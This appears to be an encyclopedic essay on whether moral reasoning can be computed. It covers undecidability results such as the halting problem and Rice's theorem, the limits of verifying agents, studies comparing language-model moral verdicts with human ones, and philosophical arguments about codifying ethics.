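# Whether moral reasoning can be computed: undecidability, hypercomputation and the verification of ethics

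## What it means for a moral question to be computable

Moral reasoning is working out what someone ought to do, and judging acts, people and rules as right or wrong. People have long asked whether a fixed method could do this. The question became more precise in the 1930s, when the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined exactly what a fixed method is and proved that no such method can solve some clearly stated problems. This made it possible to ask whether moral problems are among them.

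Views on whether moral reasoning can be computed fall into roughly three groups. Some writers hold that moral evaluation is computable, meaning that a machine could work out the verdict from the facts and the right principles. Others hold that moral judgement exceeds any algorithm, because a good judge notices things that no finite set of rules provides for. A third group grants that moral questions can be precise enough for a machine, but argues that this precision makes it possible to prove some of them uncomputable, because they contain mathematical problems that no algorithm solves. Who is right depends a good deal on the moral question. Judging an act, checking an agent and checking a whole moral theory are different problems, and computability theory, the branch of logic that studies what algorithms can do, provides the tools for telling them apart.

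### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person could carry out step by step, without insight or luck. People have used algorithms for more than four thousand years, but the exact definition dates only from 1936. Turing (1936) reached his version in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by asking what a clerk, then called a "computer", needs in order to calculate on squared paper. Finitely many symbols are enough, because among infinitely many some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart. Finitely many "states of mind" are enough for the same reason. The clerk takes in a limited number of squares at a time and changes one symbol at a time.

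These simplifications turn the clerk into a Turing machine, which has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. In Bédard's version (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025), each rule has four parts: the machine's current state, the symbol under the head, an action (write a 0, write a 1, leave a blank, move left or move right) and the next state. If the table has no rule for the current state and symbol, the machine halts, and the string under the head is its output.

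The table is a finite text, so one machine can take another machine's table as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which simulates any machine whose table is written on its tape. An ordinary computer running a program does the same, and for questions about what is computable at all, "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a function is effectively calculable exactly when a Turing machine computes it (Fox, 2024, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*). "Effectively calculable" means that a clerk could work out the function's values by rote with pen and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because effective calculability is an informal idea; Turing himself later placed it "between a theorem and a definition". The evidence for it is that very different attempts to define calculation have all picked out the same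 functions. Church's lambda calculus computes exactly these functions, and so do Python and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

The physical Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of it in 1985. Fox argues for it on the grounds that quantum mechanics, as far as anyone can tell, governs every physical system, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. The thesis is a claim about nature, so new physics could overturn it. A machine that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time would compute more than a Turing machine can, but the objection to it is that nobody could build one.

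The difference between the two theses matters for ethics because the Church–Turing thesis covers only a person who follows rules by rote. A judge who weighs a hard case by feel may be doing something else, in which case the thesis implies nothing about what the judge can settle. The physical thesis does apply to the judge if judging happens in the brain and the brain is a physical system like any other. So an argument from the limits of machines to the limits of people needs either the physical thesis or the premise that moral judgement is rule-following.

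### The halting problem

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of every member of a class of inputs, usually an infinite class. "Is this number prime?" is one, with the whole numbers as inputs. A decision problem is decidable, or computable, if one algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time. The halting problem takes a program and an input for that program, and asks whether the program, run on that input, ever stops. It is undecidable, and the proof is short. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give it in roughly this form:

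1. Suppose some program H decides the halting problem. For any program and any input, H stops and correctly reports whether that program halts on that input.
2. Write a new program Q that contains H as a part. Q takes a program p as its input and uses H to find out whether p would halt if its input were p's own text.
3. If H reports yes, Q enters an endless loop. If H reports no, Q stops at once.
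4. Run Q on its own text. By step 3, Q halts if and only if Q does not halt, which is a contradiction. So H does not exist.

A program can take another program as input, as compilers routinely do. The proof assumes nothing about how fast H runs, how much memory it has or how cleverly it is written, so the contradiction would follow even if H took a billion years over each answer.

Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that his 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor this argument. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Turing proved that no algorithm decides whether a machine is "circle-free", meaning that it produces digits forever, and that no algorithm decides whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. This printing problem is essentially the halting problem, since any program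 can be rewritten to print a special mark just before it stops. It is also the version closest to ethics. If the symbol 0 stands for a harmful command, Turing's theorem means that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and report whether it ever issues that command.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) explain in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that, by the theorem, any program that tries to check whether other programs halt will wrongly predict a halt, wrongly deny one, or give no answer on infinitely many inputs. Such a checker can still be right about a great many programs, including those without loops or jumps, which always halt.

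The halting problem is semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". One can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. A checker can also detect some programs that never halt, because a program that returns to exactly the same configuration is stuck in a loop. As Hamkins and Nenu observe, the cases that no general method catches are programs that run forever without repeating themselves. No algorithm can confirm every case in which a program never halts. If one could, running it alongside the program and waiting for whichever finished first would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

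Englert and colleagues give a short argument that most decision problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them. Every algorithm is a finite text, so the algorithms can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each set of finite texts defines a decision problem, and there are too many such sets to number. The argument is correct but has little bearing on ethics, because most of the problems without an algorithm also have no finite definition in any language. The problems that matter here are ones people can state, and their undecidability has to be proved case by case.

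### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some computable functions have it and others lack it. The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting.

Suppose a program D could decide, for every program, whether it has the property "never outputs a harmful order". Let B be a program that outputs a harmful order in every situation. For any program p and input x, we can write a third program, q, that in every situation first runs p on x, discards the result, and then does what B does. If p halts on x, q outputs harmful orders. If p does not halt on x, q never outputs anything, so it is harmless. Running D on q would therefore show whether p halts on x. No program can do this for every p and x, so D does not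 exist. Bédard uses the same construction for any non-trivial property, starting with a program that loops on every input and asking whether it has the property.

Rice's theorem has two limits that writers on machine ethics sometimes ignore, and Fox is useful on both. First, it rules out a single algorithm that sorts all programs, but someone may still be able to prove a particular program harmless. Second, it applies to the function a program computes, meaning the pairing of inputs with outputs, and not to how the program computes it. For example, "has exactly twelve states" is a non-trivial feature of Turing machines, but anyone can decide it by reading the table. Running time and memory use also fall outside the theorem. Whether "moral" describes outputs alone is a question for ethics. If it also depends on how an agent arrived at its act, Rice's theorem does not apply as it stands, and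 one would need a separate argument to show that morality is decidable or that it is not.

### Acts, agents and theories

An algorithm works on strings of symbols, so someone must describe the subject of a moral question in finitely many symbols before the question can become a decision problem. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, a survey of such problems across mathematics, treats this step as routine. A polynomial or a shape can be an input if a finite string can encode it, and the choice of encoding is unimportant as long as a machine can translate between the reasonable ones. If no finite encoding exists, the question of decidability hardly arises. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022), a paper on machine learning theory, calls a problem "trivially undecidable" if it concerns objects that nobody can present to an algorithm.

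An algorithm needs a finite string as input, such as a case written out in English. The complete physical state of a town at a given moment, with every position given to infinitely many decimal places, is not a finite string, so any description an algorithm can use leaves things out. A philosopher who believes that any detail of a situation might matter morally can object on this ground without relying on any theorem.

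The way facts are encoded can affect whether a question is computable, even when everything is finite. Suppose a moral theory requires adding two people's welfare, and each welfare level is given as a program that prints an endless decimal. If one begins 0.222… and the other 0.777…, the sum begins either 0.999… or 1.000…, depending on whether some far-off pair of digits produces a carry. Even the first digit of the sum can't be written down until that is known. Hamkins and Nenu explain that this difficulty, which Turing ran into with his own definition of computable numbers, is equivalent to the halting problem. The remedy is to represent each number by a program whose nth output is a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of it. Addition is then computable, and the numbers that can be represented are exactly the same as before. Someone who claims that a moral theory is or is not computable should therefore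 be ready to say how the facts are encoded.

With that in place, it is possible to state three tasks exactly.

Act evaluation takes as input a description of a situation and of one act that someone in it could perform. The output is yes if the act is right and no if it is not.

Agent verification takes an agent's program as input, usually with a specification, which is a precise statement of the required behaviour. The output is yes if the agent will act rightly in every situation it may meet, and no otherwise.

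The input to theory verification is a moral theory, written either as a set of axioms or as a procedure for reaching verdicts. The output is yes if the theory is consistent and gives the right verdict in every case.

An answer to one of these problems does not carry over to the others. Suppose morality consisted of a single prohibition, against opening a certain valve. Act evaluation would be trivial, because every act except opening the valve would be permissible. Agent verification would still be undecidable, because determining whether an arbitrary program ever opens the valve is Turing's printing problem. So even complete, mechanical knowledge of right and wrong would not provide a general way to tell which agents will do right. But act evaluation can be as hard as agent verification when the act is to trust or release a program, as in the railway case that Englert and colleagues construct.

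Theory verification means checking that a moral theory is consistent and that its verdicts are right. Consistency is a question of logic, and a search through everything that follows from the axioms will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. Checking the verdicts requires a standard to compare them with, which computability theory does not supply.

It also does not supply specifications. Fox notes that people have to state what they want from a machine precisely enough for it to interpret, and he quotes Bertrand Russell's warning that whatever we make precise ends up remote from what we ordinarily think. Every theorem about verification applies to the precise statement, so if that statement misses what people cared about, proving that the agent satisfies it does not prove that the agent does what they wanted.

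### Finite lists and single questions

A common mistake is to call a finite collection of cases undecidable. Suppose an ethics committee draws up a hundred dilemmas so hard that its members will never agree on any of them. The problem "given one of these hundred dilemmas, is the proposed act right?" is still decidable. A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible answer sheets, and for each sheet there is a program that looks up the answers on it. One of the sheets is correct, so there is a program that answers every question correctly. Decidability requires only that such a program exist, even if nobody knows which one it is. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with an appendix on undecidability, contains the general form of this argument.

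This argument doesn't help the committee, but it clarifies what "undecidable" can mean. A claim of undecidability requires an infinite class of inputs, so anyone who makes such a claim about ethics needs to explain where the infinity comes from. If every possible situation could be described in at most a thousand binary digits, act evaluation would be decidable by a lookup table with more than 10³⁰⁰ rows, though the table's size would be a practical obstacle.

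Agent verification remains undecidable even if the agent only ever faces one situation. Infinitely many programs might be the agent, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they do harm in that situation. To make the problem finite, one has to limit the programs as well as the situations.

The other mistake is to call a single question undecidable. Suppose we ask whether Agamemnon was wrong to sacrifice his daughter for a fair wind. If the question has an answer, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives it correctly. Poonen makes the same point about single questions in mathematics. Someone may think the question has no answer, in which case neither program is correct, but that is a view about ethics, and Turing's theorems are irrelevant to it.

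Turing saw that undecidability means that no single method answers every case, not that some cases are unanswerable. His example was the infinite sequence that records, for each number in turn, whether it describes a circle-free machine, which no machine can compute. Yet he allowed that, for all anyone knew, one might calculate as many of its digits as one liked, "but not by a uniform process"; sooner or later, one would need a new idea to calculate more.

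A single statement can be independent of a set of axioms, which means that the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. It is independent of the usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent. Logicians sometimes call such statements "undecidable" too, which causes much of the confusion. Adding an axiom can remove independence, whereas undecidability in Turing's sense does not depend on the choice of axioms.

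The two notions are still connected, as Poonen explains. If a program can list a set of axioms, and those axioms never prove a wrong answer to any instance of an undecidable problem, then they leave infinitely many instances open. If they settled every instance, a program could solve the problem by listing theorems until it reached the statement in question or its negation. If they left only finitely many open, a program could take the answers to those from a lookup table and solve the rest the same way. Both cases are impossible because no program solves an undecidable problem.

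If some class of moral questions is undecidable, any trustworthy list of moral axioms that a machine could write out leaves infinitely many questions in that class unsettled. Adding an axiom can settle one of them, but the longer list still leaves infinitely many unsettled.

If modest axioms of arithmetic cannot settle whether an agent's program will ever issue a harmful command, the program is harmless. If it ever did issue the command, a record of the run up to that moment would prove it, and the axioms are enough to check such a record. Bédard proves that for every such system of axioms, some program runs forever although the system cannot prove that it does. The corresponding result for harm is that no proof system a machine can carry out will prove every harmless agent harmless.

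### Levels of difficulty

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy, which Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed in the 1940s, ranks them by how many times their statements must alternate between "for all" and "there exists". The part that follows these quantifiers must be something a program can check in finite time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the formal definitions. A problem is Σ1 if it has the form "there is an n such that…", and Π1 if it has the form "for every n…". It is Σ2 if it has the form "there is an n such that for every m…", and Π2 if it has the form "for every n there is an m such that…". Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one, so "in every situation and at every moment" is a single "for all".

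The halting problem is Σ1, because "this program halts" means that there is a step at which it stops. Claims about an agent that runs on indefinitely spread over both levels:

| Claim about the agent | Logical form | Level | What watching it for a finite time can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does harm at some point | There is a step at which it does harm | Σ1 | Can confirm the claim, never refute it |
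| It never does harm | At every step, it does no harm | Π1 | Can refute the claim, never confirm it |
| It answers every question eventually | For every question there is a step by which it has answered | Π2 | Neither |
| It does harm only finitely often | There is a step after which, at every later step, it does no harm | Σ2 | Neither |

The last column shows what the ranking means in practice. One harmful act disproves "it never does harm", but no record of harmless acts, however long, proves it. Observation can neither prove nor disprove "it answers every question eventually", because a question unanswered for ten years may be answered tomorrow, and an agent that has answered everything so far may never answer the next question. For many programs, reading the agent's code will do better than watching it, but no algorithm does better for all programs.

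A problem's logical form shows only that it is no harder than its level. Showing that it is no easier takes a further argument, which Hamkins and Nenu give for Turing's circle-free problem. For any claim of the form "for every n there is a k such that…", one can write a program that looks for a suitable k for n = 0, prints a digit when it finds one, then goes on to n = 1, and so on. The program prints infinitely many digits exactly when the claim is true, so a method for recognising circle-free programs would settle every Π2 question. Nearly the same construction works for agents. If the program answers question n where the original prints its digit, deciding whether it eventually answers every question is as hard as any Π2 problem. If it does some harm at that point instead, it does harm only finitely often exactly when the original claim is false, so deciding whether it does so is as hard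 as any Σ2 problem. Even an oracle, an imagined device that answers every halting question, would decide only the first-level claims in the table and not the second-level ones.

These levels assume that a program can tell whether a given step is harmful. If it cannot, the levels may shift. Suppose that an injury counts as a wrong only if nobody ever remedies it. Then "this agent never wrongs anyone" means that for every injury the agent causes, there is a time at which someone remedies it, and the claim moves from Π1 to Π2. The moral theory therefore partly determines how hard the agent is to verify, and a more forgiving theory can make verification harder. In the table, for example, "it does harm only finitely often" is a weaker requirement than "it never does harm", but it is one level higher.

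## The case that moral evaluation is computable

The philosopher James Moor asked this question in a 1995 article, *Is Ethics Computable?* He had already argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that how well a computer can make a given kind of decision is an empirical matter. On his view, we cannot rule out a competent moral computer in advance, but we should not assume that one is possible either.

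People who hold that moral evaluation is computable have two main arguments. One starts from the fact that human judges are physical. The other starts from moral theories, several of which look like instructions for reaching a verdict. Both are about evaluating acts, so even if they succeed, verifying an agent remains a separate problem.

### The argument from physicalism

Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical. The argument goes like this:

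1. People make moral judgements. Someone who hears a case described can say whether the act in it was right.
2. What she says depends on her brain, the rest of her body and the sounds or marks that reach her, and all of these are physical.
3. A Turing machine can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes.
4. So some program, given the same description of the case, returns the verdict she would give.

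Step 3 is a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis. If chance plays a part in her brain, the conclusion must be slightly weaker. The program reproduces the probability of each verdict, so its verdict may differ from hers when she is torn over a case, much as her own might differ on another day.

The argument does not assume that good moral judges follow rules, which matters because the usual objection to moral computers is that such judges don't seem to follow any. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, held that all intelligent behaviour involves capacities that nobody can program, since people grasp a situation as a whole without being aware of any analysis. Moor accepted that people judge this way but not that their capacities are impossible to program. Behaviour that seems to follow no laws at one level may follow them at another, and the processes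 underneath a snap judgement may be computable even if the person making it has no access to them.

Moor also thought that the halting problem gives people no advantage over computers, because the limit seems to apply to people too. He expected computers to make fewer mistakes than people in predicting whether complicated Turing machines would halt.

For any one person, though, the conclusion that moral judgment is computable hardly needs physics. She will take in only finitely many words in her life, so a lookup table could hold her verdicts on every case she could judge. Physicalism adds that a far smaller program would be enough, since a brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms, while the number of possible texts a million characters long has well over a million digits. Only an imaginary person with unlimited time and memory could judge infinitely many cases, and facts about actual brains don't determine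 how such a person would judge.

A more serious limitation is that the argument only shows that a program could match people's verdicts, which may be wrong. If a man always forgets to carry when he adds, some program reproduces his sums, mistakes included, because his brain is as physical as anyone's. The computability of addition follows from its rules and doesn't depend on his brain. In the same way, a perfect simulation of a slave trader would reproduce his approval of the slave trade. Because people disagree about ethics, the argument yields many programs with conflicting verdicts and no indication of which to trust.

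A further premise could close this gap. It might be that some person's judgements are always right, or that for an act to be right is just for people to judge it right under suitable conditions. The second idea is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Frank and Klincewicz argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that metaethics should inform any attempt to build a machine that makes moral judgements. The argument from physicalism illustrates why, since it shows that human verdicts are computable but needs the right metaethical premise to show that correct verdicts are.

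### How closely programs match human judges

Physicalism implies that a program matching people's moral verdicts exists, but not how to write it. Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, are the closest thing to such a program so far. A language model with a cap on the length of its answers always halts, so its verdicts are computable, whatever they are. Researchers can test how closely those verdicts match people's.

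In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave the same 500 short cases to people and to models, with 100 cases each on commonsense morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and virtues. Three people from a pool of five labelled each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Any two human annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. With three annotators and two possible labels, this means each person sided with the majority on about 94% of cases, though comparing that figure with the models' scores favours people, because each person's own vote helps to make the majority.

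When annotators judged an act wrong in the commonsense cases, they also picked the principles behind the verdict from a list of ten, including harm, justice and gratitude. The overlap between two sets of reasons, measured as the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.42 between people, 0.69 between the three leading models, and 0.35 between people and models. So the models' reasons were much more uniform than people's, and they differed from people's reasons only modestly more than people's reasons differed from one another's.

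Moor would have approved of collecting the reasons, because he thought a decision-maker should be judged mostly by its justifications when it is hard to say which decisions are correct. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that recommended antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could explain which ones it had applied. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. This test is difficult to apply to language models because, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

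*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people rate moral explanations and advice. In the first, participants rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. The second used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Nine hundred participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* summarises both studies.

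It is hard to know how much of this is due to the content of the advice. In an earlier experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them, and GPT-4 scored higher than people on almost every measure. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributed the result to the model's writing style and noted that the human answers came from undergraduates. Appiah is a much stronger comparison than an undergraduate, but the worry about style applies to his column too, because readers may rate bad advice highly if it is fluent.

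Studies have also found systematic differences between models and people. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people's moral judgements rest on several distinct concerns. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. The Moral Machine, a large online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models generally favour the same choices as people did, such as sparing more lives, but do so almost without exception, whereas people were divided. Such a program can agree with the majority on every question and still simulate the population, or any individual in it, poorly.

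The match is close but imperfect. It makes the conclusion of the argument from physicalism more concrete, since there are now programs whose verdicts match people's about as closely as people's match each other's. It is not evidence that the verdicts are right, and Machidon and colleagues say explicitly that they treat the majority label as a convenient point of comparison, not as moral truth. The match also doesn't support the idea that moral theories are procedures, because nobody programmed a moral theory into these models. Even if every moral theory were hopelessly vague, a model could still have learned to predict what people say about promises.

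### Moral theories as procedures

An argument that correct moral verdicts are computable has to start from an account of what makes them correct. Act utilitarianism is the easiest to work with. Under this theory, an act is right if no alternative would produce more total welfare or, when the outcome is uncertain, if no alternative has higher expected welfare. Many utilitarians offer this as a standard for right acts rather than a method for choosing them, but a program can apply it as a method when there are few options.

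Suppose a laboratory tells a town's water engineer that there is a 10% chance the supply is contaminated. She can do nothing, tell people to boil their water, or shut off the supply. The table gives the total welfare loss in each case, measured in days of illness or equally bad nuisance.

| Act | Loss if contaminated (chance 0.1) | Loss if clean (chance 0.9) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5,000 | 0 | 500 |
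| Tell people to boil water | 800 | 100 | 170 |
| Shut off the supply | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Boiling causes 100 days of nuisance whether or not the water is clean, and if it is contaminated, people who ignore the notice suffer 700 days of illness. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 100 = 170. This is the lowest of the three, so the engineer ought to tell people to boil their water. If the chance of contamination were below about 2.3%, she should do nothing, and if it were above about 28.6%, she should shut off the supply.

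The same short program would handle any finite table of acts and outcomes whose entries are whole numbers or fractions. There are infinitely many such tables, so this is a real decision problem, and it is decidable. Some robot builders have put this approach into practice. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the consequences of each available action.

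The restriction to finite tables of fractions matters because, if a program instead supplies each value as a series of closer and closer approximations, no algorithm can tell in every case whether two acts tie exactly. A difference might appear only in a later approximation. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the expected value may not exist. *Ethics in Computing*, an undergraduate thesis (Hale, 2019), gives the example of the Cauchy–Lorentz distribution, where extreme values are so common that averages never settle. Hale concludes that computable procedures can agree with utilitarian and Kantian ethics closely enough for practical use but not exactly. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) finds that most of the problems moral theories pose would take too long to solve exactly, which is a different obstacle from being uncomputable.

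The Robohub piece describes a robot that follows Kant as much harder to imagine, but Kant's ethics also contains something like a test. A person should act only on a maxim that they could will as a universal law, where a maxim is a personal policy of doing a certain act in certain circumstances for a certain purpose. Thomas Powers proposed in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) that a computer could turn a maxim into a statement about everyone, combine it with background facts and look for a contradiction. Lavanya Singh built such a system in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), using Isabelle, a program that checks logical proofs and helps to find them. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a maxim fails if acting on it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did so.

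Kant's own example of a false promise shows how such a test works:

1. The maxim is: when I need money and cannot repay it, I will promise to repay it, in order to get a loan.
2. The universal version is: everyone who needs money and cannot repay it promises to repay it.
3. Two background facts go in. If everyone did this, lenders would stop believing such promises. Lenders who don't believe a promise don't lend.
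4. It follows that if everyone acted on the maxim, the promise would not get anyone a loan. The maxim defeats its own purpose, so acting on it is wrong.

Each step is an ordinary logical inference, so a theorem prover can find the argument. If a maxim passes the test, there is no proof of failure to find, and in a logic with unrestricted "for all" statements the search may never end. In such a logic, failing the test is semi-decidable. If there are finitely many people and finitely many yes-or-no facts, a program can check every combination, so the test is decidable.

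Ordinary moral rules have exceptions, which logicians can also formalize. Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, wrote a short program in which causing damage is wrong unless the agent was reacting to something that gave an acceptable and proportionate reason. The program classifies injuring someone over an insult as wrong, and injuring someone to fend off a physical attack as not wrong. It also classifies lying in response to a valid accusation as wrong, but drops that conclusion if someone adds the fact that the lie was needed to save a friend's life. In classical logic, new information never removes a conclusion, so the program uses a logic that treats an act as unexceptional until there is information to the contrary.

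### Values from outside the computation

A person, not the water engineer's program, decided that shutting off the supply was as bad as 300 days of illness. Suppose the engineer thinks the table exaggerates, and that nuisance of either kind is only a quarter as bad as it states. The expected loss falls to 95 for boiling and 75 for shutting off the supply, so the program now recommends shutting it off. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, and a critic can fairly say that the moral thinking took place before the program ran.

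Kant's test has the same weakness, because its verdict depends on the maxim entered. Suppose the borrower's maxim is to make false promises when he needs money, it is the fourth of May and he is wearing his late uncle's boots. If everyone in those circumstances acted on it, lenders would notice nothing, so the maxim passes. Kantians reply that this is not his real maxim, since he would have lied whatever the date or his footwear. That seems right, but they, not the program, have identified his real maxim. Applying the words in a rule also requires judgement. Lanzarone and Gobbo point out that a robot that must not "injure" anyone has to know whether humiliation counts, and they propose that it learn this from earlier cases.

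One reply is that every computation needs inputs. Multiplication is computable even though the numbers have to be supplied, and the claim is only that a machine could work out the verdict from the facts and the right principles. This defence is sound, but it greatly limits the claim, because people who disagree about ethics often disagree about the facts and principles that the program takes as given.

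Another reply is that a second program could supply the values. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson started a research programme around 2000 to show that ethics is computable, as they recount in *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), and they worked on an early system of this kind, MedEthEx. It learned from a medical ethicist, who scored possible responses to a case on four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and marked the right response. It then looked for a rule that fitted all the ethicist's answers. But as *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at most it could predict what its own trainer would say. The values still came from outside the program, as did the choice of trainer.

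The best reply is that computability requires only that a suitable program exist. If the correct values can be written down in finitely many symbols, some program contains them. The objection is then about knowledge, because nobody knows which program to run. It can also be about authority. Moor held that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, because we want computers to work for our ends. That is a reason to withhold the decision even from a machine that could make it.

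This leaves the possibility that no finite statement of the correct values exists. Lanzarone and Gobbo conclude that ethics for computers does not seem to follow from finitely many axioms and "therefore is un-computable in general", although a machine that learns from experience could handle part of it. But a theory can need infinitely many axioms and still be computable. Take the theory whose axioms are "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things" and so on without end. No finite list of axioms in the same vocabulary is equivalent to it, yet an algorithm decides every statement in that vocabulary, because a short program can generate the whole list. So an endless supply of moral principles would not make ethics uncomputable if the principles followed a pattern. An opponent would have to argue that no program could generate them.

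## The case that moral judgement exceeds any algorithm

Some moral philosophers argue that no set of rules can capture what a good moral judge knows, a claim they call uncodifiability. A few philosophers and scientists argue that human minds can do things no Turing machine can, at least in mathematics. People have used both arguments to conclude that no machine could judge acts as well as a good person does. The two arguments are independent, and uncodifiability supports that conclusion much less than it first seems to.

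### Rules that run out

Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell a story about the playwright Jean Kerr to illustrate that following rules well takes a grasp of their point as well as their wording. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her three young sons to stay out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and keep their bicycles off the front steps. Just before the guests arrived, she found that the boys had eaten the daisies on the dining table. She could have added a rule about daisies, but the boys might then have eaten something else that she hadn't forbidden.

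In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that all of morality is like this. On his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require. Usually this means attending to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right, even if respecting it will upset somebody else. She has to tell these cases apart, so she cannot be fully kind without also being fair. When several concerns bear on a situation, she sees one fact as salient. For example, she notices that a friend is in trouble and misses a pleasant party to talk to him. McDowell denies that there is a fixed ranking of concerns for each type of situation, which someone could write down. He argues that however carefully people drew up a code, applying it mechanically would sooner or later give a verdict that seemed wrong to them.

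McDowell's claim amounts to saying that every code gets some case wrong, which gives it the same form as an undecidability theorem. But Turing's argument includes a method for turning any proposed checker into an input that it gets wrong, and McDowell has no such method for finding a case that a given code misjudges. He relies on how implausible it seems that a code could capture an adult's moral outlook, and people's sense of what is plausible here comes from codes short enough to write and apply. That is good evidence that a ten-page code will fail, but weak evidence about a program with a trillion instructions.

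McDowell expected readers to resist, because many people assume that anyone who reasons consistently must be following a rule that someone could state. He answered with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to "add 2" correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the rule his teacher meant and the one he turns out to be following. McDowell concluded that people agree on how to go on, even in arithmetic, because they share a sense of which things are alike, not because a rule operates mechanically inside them. Moral judgement depends more obviously on the same shared sense, so the lack of a formula is no reason to doubt that moral judgements can be correct.

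This is a persuasive defence of judging without a formula, but it can't show that moral judgement is uncomputable, because it applies equally to adding 2, which is plainly computable. McDowell himself allows that a physiological mechanism might explain what a person does next. Seo and Thorson also draw on Wittgenstein, but they assume that human moral reasoning is a form of computation. In their view, the difficulty is that a community decides whether someone has applied a rule correctly, and in ethics there may be no community that everyone accepts as the judge.

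### Reasons that depend on context

Moral particularists deny that morality rests on principles. Jonathan Dancy, their best-known defender, argues from "holism" about reasons, the view that a fact that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive, and may be a stronger reason than usual if everyone is too sombre.

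Moral reasoning could be codifiable even if holism is true, because the effects of context might themselves follow rules. Kant arguably held one such rule, that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when that happiness is consistent with the moral law. Lanzarone and Gobbo's program also handles context by rule, withdrawing its verdict against a lie when its input includes the fact that the lie saved a friend's life.

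Particularists usually accept supervenience, the claim that two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. It follows that some function pairs each complete non-moral description with a verdict. Both sides of the debate agree that this function is not a moral principle, since it may be a vast list of unrelated cases, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing. But an algorithm doesn't have to explain anything. A program that computed the function would give the right verdicts even if there were no moral principles. Supervenience leaves open whether such a program exists.

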